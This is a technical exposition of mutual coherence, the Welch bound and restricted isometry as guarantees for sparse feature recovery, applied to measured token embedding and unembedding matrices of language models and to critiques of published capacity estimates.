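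No bound that depends only on $\mu$ can improve on this one. Tropp's example is $d+1$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions with the same angle between every pair, such as three vectors in the plane at 120°. They have $\mu = 1/d$ and add up to zero, so the null space contains $(1, \dots, 1)$. The null space property fails for that vector once $k$ reaches $(d+1)/2$, and the theorem covers only $k$ below that value.

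In *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014) showed that the condition $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$ for orthogonal matching pursuit relaxes towards $\mu < 1/k$ when the coefficients fall off steeply, so the certified $k$ can nearly double. They also proved that coherence alone can't give a better guarantee than $\mu < 1/k$. At $\mu = 1/k$, some $k+1$ columns may add up to zero, and then a column outside the support is a combination of the columns inside it. Vompa observed that language model activations have coefficients that fall off steeply, so the relaxed condition is relevant here, but the full factor of two needs very strong decay.

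### The Welch bound

$\mu$ can't be zero when $A$ has more columns than rows. The rank of the Gram matrix $G = A^\top A$ of all $N$ columns limits how small $\mu$ can get.

$G$ has rank at most $d$, so at most $d$ of its eigenvalues are nonzero. None are negative, and they add up to the trace, which is $N$. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal to $N/d$, so that sum is at least $N^2/d$. It also equals the sum of all squared entries of $G$, which is $N$ from the diagonal plus the squared cosines. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the $N(N-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives

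$$\text{mean of } \cos^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}},$$

because the largest squared cosine is at least the mean. The argument is really about the average overlap, and the bound on the maximum comes along for free.

Equality requires all $d$ nonzero eigenvalues to be equal, which makes the columns a tight frame, and all the cosines to have the same absolute value. An arrangement with both properties is an equiangular tight frame. Real ones are rare, partly because $N$ can't exceed $d(d+1)/2$. The matrices $a_i a_i^\top$ have inner products $\cos^2$, and if these are all equal and less than 1, the matrices are linearly independent. Symmetric $d \times d$ matrices form a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$, so there can be at most that many of them.

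Arithmetic can also prevent a real matrix from attaining the Welch bound. For an equiangular tight frame, $G = I + \mu S$, where $S$ has zeros on its diagonal and $\pm1$ elsewhere. $S$ has the eigenvalue $-1/\mu$ with multiplicity $N-d$ and one other eigenvalue with multiplicity $d$. Because $S$ has whole-number entries, any irrational eigenvalue would have a conjugate with the same multiplicity. If $N \neq 2d$, the two multiplicities differ, so $1/\mu$ must be a whole number. For $N = 32{,}000$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the Welch bound gives $1/\mu \approx 68.5$, so no real matrix of that shape attains it.

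Real matrices can still come close at some shapes. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) mention the identity matrix beside a scaled Hadamard matrix (a square matrix with entries of equal magnitude and perpendicular columns). At $d = 4{,}096$, the combined matrix has 8,192 columns and a coherence of exactly $1/64$.

### Why coherence stops at √d

When $N$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound is close to $1/\sqrt d$. Putting that into the theorem gives

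$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \sqrt d\right)$$

for every matrix, however good. The ceiling is 14 active features at $d = 768$, 32 at 4,096, 45 at 8,192 and 64 at 16,384. It is a little higher if $N$ is only a few times $d$. Doubling the certified $k$ takes four times the width.

This limit comes from the method of proof. At $d = 4{,}096$, the spark can guarantee uniqueness up to 2,048 active features, while coherence guarantees it only up to 32. The gap arises because the Gershgorin step bounds the worst case, in which $2k-1$ cosines all have size $\mu$ and push in the same direction. In a typical group of columns, most cosines are much smaller than $\mu$ and their signs are mixed.

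The argument above also works with fourth or higher powers of the cosines in place of squares, which slightly lowers the ceiling on $k$ for dictionaries with very many columns. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the general inequality. For a million columns in 768 dimensions, fourth powers raise the lower bound on $\mu$ from 0.036 to 0.039 and lower the ceiling on $k$ from 14 to 13.

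### Worked numbers for 32,000 columns in 4,096 dimensions

| Matrix | $\mu$ | Largest $k$ guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welch bound (out of reach for real vectors at this shape) | 0.0146 | 34 |
| Columns optimised for low coherence, by Guha's fit | 0.025 | 20 |
| Random columns | 0.095 | 5 |
| Any matrix with one pair at cosine ⅓ | at least ⅓ | 1 |
| Any matrix with one pair at cosine 0.8 | at least 0.8 | 1 |

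The second row comes from Guha, who started from random unit vectors and minimised the sum of their cosines raised to a power between 40 and 60, which mainly penalises the largest cosines. The results fitted $\mu \approx \sqrt{1.293\,\ln(N/d)/d}$. This fit describes what the optimiser reached in 5,000 steps, and arrangements with lower coherence may exist. Trained embeddings are not optimised for this objective.

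The value for random columns needs some care. The cosine between two random unit vectors is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, here 1/64, so it exceeds $t$ in size with probability around $e^{-dt^2/2}$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs. The largest cosine sits near the $t$ at which the expected number of pairs above it drops to about one, which gives

$$\mu \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{d}} \approx 0.10 .$$

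Cai and Jiang (2011) derived the limiting behaviour rigorously in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*. At this size the formula slightly overestimates the coherence, and a direct calculation from the Gaussian tail gives a typical value of 0.095. Both values guarantee a sparsity of 5.

Two similar formulas in the literature give different answers. Lu gives $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, about 0.071, which would certify 7 active features. That is the size of the largest cosine between *one given column* and all the others, and the maximum over all pairs is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. Guha's fit for random vectors, $\sqrt{3.029 \ln N/d}$, gives 0.088 and would certify 6. Guha drew 1,000 random matrices of each shape and kept the one with the lowest maximum, so the fit gives a lower value than a typical draw would. A guarantee for 7 active features based only on Lu's formula is false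 for most random matrices of this shape.

Certifying $k = 20$ for 32,000 random columns through coherence would require $d$ to be about 63,000, nearly twice the number of columns.

The last two rows of the table matter most for learned matrices. Certifying $k = 2$ requires $\mu < \tfrac13$, so a single pair of columns with absolute cosine similarity of ⅓ or more reduces the guarantee to $k = 1$, where the theorem guarantees only that no two columns are parallel. This holds whether the pair's similarity is 0.34 or 0.99, and even if the other 512 million pairs are orthogonal. Such a pair is unsurprising in a vocabulary that contains both "cat" and "Cat".

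Dropping columns can recover part of the guarantee. For a target $k$, call two columns neighbours if their absolute cosine is at least $1/(2k-1)$. Any set in which no two columns are neighbours satisfies the theorem at that $k$, so the guarantee holds for $k$-sparse vectors supported on the set, provided that the decoder searches only within it. The per-column list from step 4 gives the number of columns that have no neighbour. If only a few hundred tokens out of 32,000 have one, dropping them leaves a guarantee that covers nearly all of the columns, even when $\mu$ is large. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and a later section covers the sharper certificates that use sums of cosines.

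A guarantee based on $\mu$ can go beyond $\sqrt d$ if it only has to hold with high probability for a random sparse vector. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) reports a bound, based on work by Tropp, under which basis pursuit recovers a sparse vector drawn from a random model with probability at least $1 - 2N e^{-1/(8\mu^2 k)}$. The certified $k$ then grows like $1/\mu^2$, up to a logarithm, so it is of order $d/\log N$ for matrices with the smallest $\mu$. At the present size, the constants cancel nearly all of the gain. With $\mu$ at the Welch bound and a required success probability of 99%, the formula certifies $k = 37$, compared with 34 for the guarantee that covers every sparse vector. With $\mu = 0.095$, it doesn't certify even $k = 1$, though basis pursuit may still succeed there.

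### Overlap statistics that are not μ

Papers on superposition report several summaries of the Gram matrix, sometimes under the name "coherence" and even with the letter $\mu$. The theorem uses only the largest absolute cosine. The table gives the usual summaries for 32,000 random columns in 4,096 dimensions, with the sparsity that would result from substituting each for $\mu$ in $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$.

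| Statistic | Value | $k$ from the formula | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute cosine | 0.095 | 5 | Yes |
| Each column's largest absolute cosine, averaged over columns | 0.067 | 7 | No |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.031 | 16 | No |
| Root mean square cosine | 0.0156 | 32 | No |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.00024 | 2,048 | No |

Miller and colleagues use the last of these, which they call "mean self-coherence" and write as $\mu$. It suits their purpose because they bound an average error. After an intervention on one feature, they compare the model's output with the output that the true feature values would give, and they bound the expected squared gap, averaged over features. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention is proportional to the mean squared cosine. Svozil's *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2026) uses a similar average for reading a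 feature, and estimates the typical error at order $\sqrt{k/d}$ if the $k$ active features have similar strengths and overlaps of random sign. For $k = 34$ that is about 0.09, which a threshold could easily tolerate. The worst-case bound for the same random columns is $k\mu \approx 3.2$, where $\mu$ is now the mutual coherence, and this is about three times the signal.

The mean squared cosine and the maximum can also change independently. By the inequality in the Welch argument, no matrix of this shape has a mean squared cosine below 0.00021. Random columns, at 0.00024, are close to that limit, although their maximum is over six times the Welch bound. Replacing two of these columns with a pair at cosine 0.8 lowers the guaranteed sparsity from 5 to 1 but changes the mean squared cosine by only about five parts in a million.

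Guha uses the mean plus two standard deviations to estimate how much overlap a model tolerates between unrelated directions. Guha describes this threshold as a heuristic meant to exclude the right-hand tail, which contains tokens with related meanings or spellings. That is reasonable for describing the bulk of the distribution, but the coherence theorem applies to every pair, including related tokens. In a Gaussian distribution, 2.3% of values lie above such a threshold, which at this size is more than 11 million pairs.

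Guha wrongly puts this threshold into formulas fitted to the maximum. For Llama 2 7B the threshold is 0.0645, and the formula for random vectors then allows only 277 directions, against a vocabulary of 32,000. Random vectors fall short by an even wider margin. For 32,000 random columns the threshold is 0.031, and the same formula allows about four of them. The shortfall is therefore not evidence about training, though Guha takes it as a sign that training packs directions far more tightly than chance does. It arises because the formula predicts the largest of $N^2/2$ values, which depends much more strongly on $N$ than the width of the bulk that the threshold measures.

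## Coherence measured in the embeddings and unembeddings of language models

Almost no papers report the mutual coherence of a language model's embedding matrix. Most report the average cosine, the spread of the cosines, or a threshold computed from both. These figures show how a trained matrix compares with a random one, but they can't provide a recovery guarantee. A few nearest-neighbour measurements are enough to determine what coherence can guarantee.

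### Guha's survey of token embeddings

Guha computed the cosine between every pair of token embeddings in 45 open models and took the mean plus two standard deviations as each model's threshold. The threshold is below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Nearly all of those 14 have tied weights, and most are small.

For random unit vectors the same statistic is $2/\sqrt d$. The table sets the two side by side for some of the models.

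| Model | Width $d$ | Guha's threshold | Random vectors, $2/\sqrt d$ | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.0645 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 | 12 |
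| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

Even Phi 2, which has the lowest ratio in the survey, has more overlap in the bulk of its distribution than random vectors of the same width, so all 45 models do. Guha's claim that training packs directions with less overlap than chance does not hold when trained and random vectors are compared using the same statistic.

Training could not have improved much on random vectors here, because for a matrix of Llama 2 7B's shape they are already within about 7% of the lowest threshold that the Welch argument allows.

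The distributions of cosine similarities are shifted slightly above zero. The average cosine between tens of thousands of vectors can't be noticeably negative, because the squared length of the sum of the normalized vectors would then be negative. Guha attributes the shift to an "aversion to negative similarities", but this constraint already accounts for its direction, so only its size needs explaining.

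The larger low-overlap models have lower thresholds, which Guha interprets as a possible preference for tight orthogonality over capacity. But the random baseline, $2/\sqrt d$, falls faster with width than the thresholds do, so the wider models are less tightly orthogonal relative to chance. Among the low-overlap models, the median ratio of threshold to baseline is 1.5 for the six with widths up to 3,072 and 2.8 for the seven with widths of 7,168 or more.

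### A shared direction accounts for much of the overlap

Guha's threshold combines the shift of the whole distribution with its spread, which have different consequences. *LLaCO* reports the two separately for eight models, without centring. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the mean is 0.0161 and the standard deviation is 0.0196, which reproduces Guha's figure for Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.0156, so the spread is only a quarter wider than chance, and the shift accounts for two thirds of the threshold's excess over random.

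Gemma 7B is an extreme case, but the shift can also be very large in older and smaller models. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measured thirteen such models and found average cosines of 0.27 for GPT-2 small, 0.44 for the uncased base version of BERT (Google's 2018 language model) and 0.53 for DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. The blog post *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* reports an average above 0.9 for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo.

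Vectors can have a large average cosine and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose every unit embedding is $\sqrt\rho\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,v_j$, where $c$ is a unit vector common to all tokens and $v_j$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The cosine between two tokens is then $\rho + (1-\rho)\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$, so $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$ is the original cosine minus $\rho$, divided by $1-\rho$. For GPT-2 small, taking $\rho = 0.27$ and Luisto's standard deviation of 0.054 for the original cosines gives a standard deviation of 0.074 for $\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$. That is about twice the 0.036 for random vectors in 768 dimensions, a much smaller departure from chance than the raw threshold of 0.38 suggests. This is an estimate, since real embeddings don't all have the same component along $c$.

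A common offset uses up only one dimension, and an analyst can subtract it whenever the coefficients have a known sum, so Guha goes too far in concluding that embeddings with a high average "cannot serve as distinguishable, near-orthogonal directions". The division into two groups is also less clean outside this sample. No model in the survey has a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, but in Luisto's data RoBERTa base is at 0.13, T5 base at 0.16 and T5 small at 0.18.

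### Nearest neighbours and the guaranteed sparsity

The distributions also have a right tail that random vectors lack. Guha attributes much of it to "primary tokens", each of which is the nearest neighbour of many others, typically more than ten. Variants such as "cat" and "Cat" cluster around these tokens. The embeddings also reflect looser relations of meaning. After removing tokens that contain the query words, the 40 embeddings nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" include both "queen" and "girl", although "queen" doesn't come first.

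*LLaCO* measured this tail directly. For each model, it compared 4,096 random tokens with the whole vocabulary, leaving out special tokens, and recorded each token's highest cosine with any other token and how many of its cosines exceeded fixed levels. Four of the eight models (the two LLaDA models, Dream and Nemotron) are diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise.

| Model | Highest cosine, median token | Highest cosine, 99th percentile | Neighbours above 0.3, per token | Share of vocabulary with a guarantee at $k = 2$ |
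| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.4 | at least 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.4 | at least 72% |
| Dream 7B | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1.7 | at least 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.8 | at least 50% |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.34 | 0.60 | 2.1 | at least 32% |
| LLaDA-8B | 0.42 | 0.68 | 5.0 | at least 17% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 0.47 | 0.75 | 8.1 | at least 11% |
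| Moonlight-16B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 12.3 | at least 8% |

The sample gives only a lower limit on the mutual coherence $\mu$. One sampled token in a hundred has a neighbour at or above the 99th percentile, so $\mu$ is at least 0.5 in all eight models, and in seven of them the sample contains a pair above 0.7. The coherence theorem requires $\mu$ to be below ⅓ for $k = 2$, so it guarantees only $k = 1$ for all eight matrices.

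In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the cosine between a token's vector and its nearest neighbour averages 0.34, compared with about 0.07 among 130,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. About 0.12% of the model's pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.1. With 128,000 tokens, that is some 10 million pairs, whereas the same number of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have about one.

The last column follows from these counts. Two tokens are neighbours here if their cosine is at least ⅓, and any set of tokens with no neighbouring pair keeps its guarantee at $k = 2$. Where the median token's highest cosine is below ⅓, at least half the vocabulary has no neighbours. Otherwise, by Turán's theorem, if tokens have $m$ neighbours on average, some set containing at least a fraction $1/(m+1)$ of them has no neighbouring pair. Counting neighbours above 0.3 overstates $m$, which makes the bound conservative.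 However, the bound ignores large negative cosines, which *LLaCO* didn't count and which Luisto's distributions hardly contain. It also has some error from using a sample of 4,096 tokens.

An analyst could still obtain a guarantee for two simultaneous tokens across most of Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, but across only a small part of Moonlight's. At $k = 3$ the coherence limit drops to 0.2, and in every model more than half the tokens have a neighbour at or above that limit.

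Retraining a model is unlikely to remove the tail. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximated each token's vector by a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours and found that, for most tokens, the weights were very similar across language models. The close pairs therefore seem to come from the language the models learn rather than from a particular initialisation.

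### Tokens that training never used

Not every close pair reflects meaning. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, show that the unembedding vectors of tokens absent from the training data drift towards one another. Their argument is short. If token $i$ never appears as a target, gradient descent changes its vector $w_i$ in two ways. Weight decay shrinks it by a factor, and the loss pushes it away from the final vectors $h$ in proportion to the probability that the model gives to token $i$. For two unseen tokens, the gap between their vectors after one step satisfies

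$$\|w_i' - w_j'\| \le \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\right)\|w_i - w_j\|,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ a bound on the length of $h$, and $p$ the largest probability the model gives to either token on the training data. As the model learns never to predict them, $p$ goes to zero. Once $r^2p < \lambda$, the gap shrinks at every step, and both vectors approach the same point.

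The proof is for plain gradient descent, with layer normalisation keeping $h$ bounded. The same researchers also trained small transformers on logic puzzles with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and held out 100 tokens. The unseen tokens' vectors again became nearly parallel, even without weight decay, a case the lemma doesn't cover.

Google deliberately left 99 of the 262,144 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary unused. In the instruction-tuned models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the average cosine among these tokens is 0.78, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24, respectively. For a random sample of 100 used tokens, it is 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Since a maximum is at least as large as an average, the unused tokens alone make $\mu$ at least 0.78 in the 1B model. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned that model on logic puzzles, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with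 unused tokens as variable names, but fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

An analyst who wants to know how a matrix treats real words should first find the under-trained tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) averages the unembedding vectors of tokens known to be unused, then ranks every other token by its cosine distance to that average. Tokens at a small distance are probably under-trained. If the embedding matrix is separate, a short embedding vector is another clue, because weight decay pulls the embeddings of rarely seen tokens towards zero. With tied weights, the cosine test is the appropriate one. Removing under-trained tokens won't restore the guarantee for the whole matrix, since pairs such as "cat" and "Cat" still overlap, but it separates pairs that overlap because of their meaning from pairs that overlap because training didn't push them apart.

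### Embeddings against unembeddings, and the effect of tying

In several models with untied weights, Guha compared each token's embedding with its unembedding and found the two largely orthogonal. The two matrices also have noticeably different cosine distributions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* fitted a linear map from the input matrix to the output matrix, but the average cosine between matching tokens still reached only 0.57 in the untied OLMo model and 0.44 in Pythia, so the matrices differ by more than a rotation. The coherence of one matrix therefore can't be used as an estimate of the other's.

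The Gemma 3 models complicate Guha's suggestion that tying discourages near-orthogonal structure. All of them are tied, yet their thresholds in the survey fall from 0.42 at width 640 to 0.20, 0.086 and 0.074 at widths 1,152, 3,840 and 5,376. The two widest are in the low-overlap group, so tying can't be sufficient for high overlap.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied tying under controlled conditions in small models and found the opposite effect from the one Guha suspects. Tied matrices had lower average cosine similarity than untied ones and higher effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors spread over. The two findings are compatible because the controlled study compares tied matrices with untied *unembeddings*, while Guha compares them with untied *embeddings*. Tied matrices resemble unembeddings, so Guha's split may partly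 reflect the difference between the two roles. The split also mixes tying with model size. To isolate the effect of tying, one should compare tied and untied unembeddings at a fixed width.

### Mean squared overlap in four model families

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, took their measurements on the unembedding side. They scaled each row of the unembedding to unit length and computed all the absolute cosines in blocks of 8,192 rows, for four families:

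- OPT, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters
- Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion
- GPT-2, in its four sizes
- Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion

For each model they recorded the mean and variance of the cosines, which together give the mean squared overlap. They report that this overlap falls roughly as $1/d$, but they call the data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to it.

They chose this statistic to explain why larger models have lower loss. If the final vector points along the correct token's row, the probability assigned to each wrong token depends on the overlap between that token's row and the correct one. Expanding the loss for small overlaps gives a term proportional to the sum of their squares, so the part of the loss due to overlap should fall as $1/d$. Their fit to the losses of all four families on four text datasets gives an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, reasonably close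 to 1.

The trend in overlaps is weak evidence that training has achieved anything, because random vectors also follow it and come close to the lowest possible value. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested this for the interference left by the best linear read-out. They generated seven random matrices with shapes matched to real dictionaries, and the interference for all seven was within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum.

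A matrix can have the lowest possible mean squared overlap and still contain the worst possible pair of columns. Borobia and colleagues construct an example by placing copies of one orthogonal basis side by side. Eight copies in 4,096 dimensions give 32,768 columns whose mean squared cosine is exactly the Welch minimum for that shape. But every column has seven exact duplicates, so $\mu = 1$ and no decoder can determine which copy is active. A matrix that follows Liu, Liu and Gore's $1/d$ trend could therefore be random, carefully arranged, or full of duplicates.

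At least one of the four families is also far off the trend. GPT-2 ties its weights, so its unembedding is the matrix that Luisto measured. His mean and standard deviation for GPT-2 small imply a mean squared cosine of 0.076, 58 times $1/768$. For GPT-2 medium the value is 0.098, about 100 times $1/1{,}024$, so it rises with width between these two models. Nearly all of the mean squared cosine comes from the shared direction, which doesn't affect an unembedding's predicted probabilities and so can't contribute to the loss that Liu and colleagues want to explain. Centring the rows would have tested their theory better.

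### Guha's capacity formula

Guha turns the threshold into an estimate of how many nearly perpendicular directions a model's space can hold, which he calls representational capacity. He starts from the fit to optimised vectors that the previous section used, solved for the number of vectors:

$$N \le d\, e^{d\varepsilon^2/C}, \qquad C \approx 1.293,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's threshold. For his table he uses a version with four fitted constants. It gives Llama 2 7B about 40 million directions, of which the embedding and unembedding vectors take about 64,000. The rest, on this account, is room for features.

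Guha acknowledges that his estimate describes what is geometrically possible, not what the model uses, and Svozil makes the same distinction. He also notes that the threshold is a heuristic and that the result depends on it exponentially. At a width of 8,192, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimated capacity by nearly a million. Guha therefore recommends using the estimate only to compare models.

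Even that use is doubtful, because the estimates depend heavily on the choice of formula. The one-constant formula gives Llama 2 7B about 2 billion directions, over 50 times the figure from the four-constant version, although the two fit the data almost equally well. The data stop at 32,000 vectors, so any estimate in the millions is a long extrapolation. The comparison between models is also backwards, because a model whose embeddings overlap more gets a larger $\varepsilon$, and so a larger estimated capacity. Llama 2 70B gets $8 \times 10^{15}$ directions and Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same width, gets $4 \times 10^7$, solely because the older model's embeddings overlap more. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an outlier, but the formula would raise the estimate for any model with more overlap in the same way.

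The formula is also not an upper bound, although Guha describes it as one. A known construction gives 2,049 orthonormal bases in 4,096 dimensions, with a cosine of exactly $\pm 1/64$ between any two vectors from different bases. Together these bases contain 8.4 million vectors with $\mu = 1/64$, whereas both versions of Guha's formula give only about 9,000 at $\varepsilon = 1/64$. Much better packings therefore exist than the ones Guha's optimiser found.

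### From embeddings to hidden features

Embedding overlap indicates how many features a model can represent only if features tolerate the same overlap. Guha supports this hypothesis by noting that attention and feed-forward layers read the shared space through inner products, so the same interference should constrain everything in it. He proposes testing this by measuring near-orthogonality in the intermediate layers.

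There are good reasons to doubt that the overlap between a model's token embeddings shows how much overlap it can tolerate between features. Before the first attention layer, each position holds exactly one token's vector. "Cat" and "cat" never occur together there, so they can share a direction without interfering. Features in the middle of a network are active several at a time, and how much overlap they can tolerate depends on which ones occur together. Svozil suggests that a model may separate most widely the features it often has to read at once, but the embedding doesn't show which features those are. GPT-Neo's embeddings have an average cosine above 0.9, and if its features overlapped that much, it could hardly tell any of them apart. Guha accepts that models in the high-overlap group may still keep their features nearly perpendicular.

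If the full dictionary includes the tokens' vectors as columns, its coherence is at least as high as theirs. For the eight models that *LLaCO* measured, the dictionary's coherence is then at least 0.5, so the coherence theorem guarantees only $k = 1$ for it as well.

Each token's vector may instead be a sum of more basic features. For example, "cat" could be the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors for the animal, the noun and the lower-case spelling, and "Cat" could share the first two but have a different third vector, perpendicular to the other three. The two tokens would have a cosine of ⅔, which rules out a guarantee at $k = 2$ for the embedding matrix, even though the features have a coherence of zero. High cosines between related tokens would then come from shared features and place no lower limit on the coherence of the features themselves.

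## Testing restricted isometry and showing that it fails

Coherence depends only on a matrix's worst pair of columns, and it gives no guarantee beyond $k = 1$ for any of the embeddings in the previous section. Restricted isometry depends on whole groups of columns, and it gives much better guarantees for random matrices. It mostly doesn't help for trained embeddings, and showing this takes very little computation. Working out how much the failure matters is harder, because some failures don't harm recovery.

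### What a small δ guarantees

Uniqueness needs only $\delta_{2k} < 1$. Suppose two $k$-sparse vectors give the same $h$, and let $v$ be their difference. Then $v$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $Av = 0$. The lower bound in the restricted isometry inequality gives $(1-\delta_{2k})\|v\|^2 \le \|Av\|^2 = 0$, so $v = 0$ and the two vectors are equal.

Basis pursuit needs a smaller $\delta_{2k}$. Bandeira and colleagues prove the version with threshold ⅓ by deriving the null space property, in three steps.

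1. If two vectors $x$ and $x'$ have disjoint supports of at most $k$ positions each, then $|\langle Ax, Ax'\rangle| \le \delta_{2k}\|x\|\,\|x'\|$. This follows from applying the inequality to $x + x'$ and $x - x'$ and subtracting.
2. Take a null vector $v$, and cut it into blocks of $k$ entries in order of decreasing size: $v_0$ holds the $k$ largest, $v_1$ the next $k$, and so on. Since $Av = 0$, $Av_0$ is minus the sum of the other $Av_j$. Step 1 then gives $\|v_0\| \le \frac{\delta_{2k}}{1-\delta_{2k}} \sum_{j\ge1} \|v_j\|$.
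3. Every entry of $v_j$ is at most the average entry of the block before it, so $\|v_j\|$ is at most the sum of absolute entries of $v_{j-1}$ divided by $\sqrt k$. Adding these up, the $k$ largest entries of $v$ hold at most a fraction $\delta_{2k}/(1-\delta_{2k})$ of its total absolute sum. For $\delta_{2k} < \tfrac13$ that is less than half, which is the null space property.

The sharp threshold that Levine quotes comes from Cai and Zhang's *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013). They proved that basis pursuit recovers every $k$-sparse vector if $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.707$, and that for any larger threshold there are matrices, at large enough $k$, that meet it but on which basis pursuit fails for some $k$-sparse vector. Older papers give thresholds of 0.414, 0.472, 0.497 and ½, which are also sufficient, but a matrix that misses one of them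 may still meet the sharp one.

Their theorem also covers noise. If $h = Ax + e$ with $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$, basis pursuit picks the vector with the smallest absolute sum among those whose measurements lie within $\varepsilon$ of $h$. For a $k$-sparse $x$ and $\delta = \delta_{2k}$, its error is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2(1+\delta)}}{1-\sqrt2\,\delta}\;\varepsilon .$$

The factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 3.5 at $\delta = 0.1$, 5.6 at 0.3, 24 at 0.6 and 367 at 0.7. The noise guarantee is therefore of little practical use for a matrix that only just passes the threshold.

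Some papers define restricted isometry with lengths instead of squared lengths, so their constants are not directly comparable with those used here. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, 2019) does this. A constant of 0.4 under its definition allows squared lengths to grow by a factor of 1.96, which is $\delta = 0.96$ here.

### One close pair is enough

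For a set $S$ of $s$ columns, the squared length of $Ax$, for unit vectors $x$ supported on $S$, ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of the columns' Gram matrix. Let $\alpha_s$ be the smallest such eigenvalue over all sets of $s$ columns, and $\beta_s$ the largest. Then

$$\delta_s = \max(\beta_s - 1,\; 1 - \alpha_s).$$

Computing $\delta_s$ exactly means checking every set, but showing that it is large takes a single bad one.

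Two unit columns with cosine $c$ have the eigenvalues $1 + c$ and $1 - c$, so $\delta_2 = \mu$. A bad pair also stays available at higher sparsity, because $\delta_s$ can't fall as $s$ grows. If any two columns have an absolute cosine of 0.707 or more, the condition $\delta_{2k} < 1/\sqrt2$ fails at $k = 1$ and at every larger $k$. In *LLaCO*'s sample, one token in a hundred has a neighbour at 0.81 or above in Moonlight-16B, and at 0.75 or above in LLaDA2.0-mini, so both matrices fail at $k = 1$. (Basis pursuit still recovers every 1-sparse vector from them unless two columns are parallel, so only the restricted isometry condition fails.)

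A pair of columns with a cosine just below the threshold is nearly enough to show that the condition fails at $k = 2$. Suppose two columns have a cosine of 0.7, and a third has a cosine of 0.06 with each of them. The largest eigenvalue for the three is at least 1.71, so $\delta_4 \ge \delta_3 > 0.707$. Seven of the eight models in *LLaCO* have a pair above 0.7. In vocabularies of this size, a third token with that much overlap with both is almost certain to exist, so these seven models almost certainly fail the condition at $k = 2$.

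A matrix with a close pair may still satisfy other conditions of this type, though. Cai and Zhang proved that $\delta_{tk} < \sqrt{(t-1)/t}$ is sufficient for any $t \ge \tfrac43$, and the familiar condition is the case $t = 2$. At $k = 1$ and $t = 3$ the condition is $\delta_3 < 0.816$, which a matrix with $\mu = 0.75$ could still meet.

The overall scale of the matrix also needs care. $A$ and $2A$ have the same null space, but their restricted isometry constants differ. Multiplying $A$ by the best possible constant changes $\delta_s$ to

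$$\frac{\beta_s - \alpha_s}{\beta_s + \alpha_s},$$

which is below $1/\sqrt2$ exactly when $\beta_s/\alpha_s < 3 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 5.83$. This ratio is the better thing to test, because an analyst can't repair a ratio above 5.83 by rescaling. For a single pair the two tests agree: $(1+c)/(1-c)$ reaches 5.83 exactly when $c$ reaches 0.707. For larger sets they can differ a lot. By the same formula, if every $2k$ columns are independent, some rescaling brings $\delta_{2k}$ below 1, so the uniqueness condition at the top of this section is really the spark condition with a scale attached.

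### An average cosine is enough

No search at all is necessary when the cosines lean to one side. Let $m$ be the average cosine, with its sign, over all pairs of different columns. Then

$$\delta_k \ge (k-1)\,m .$$

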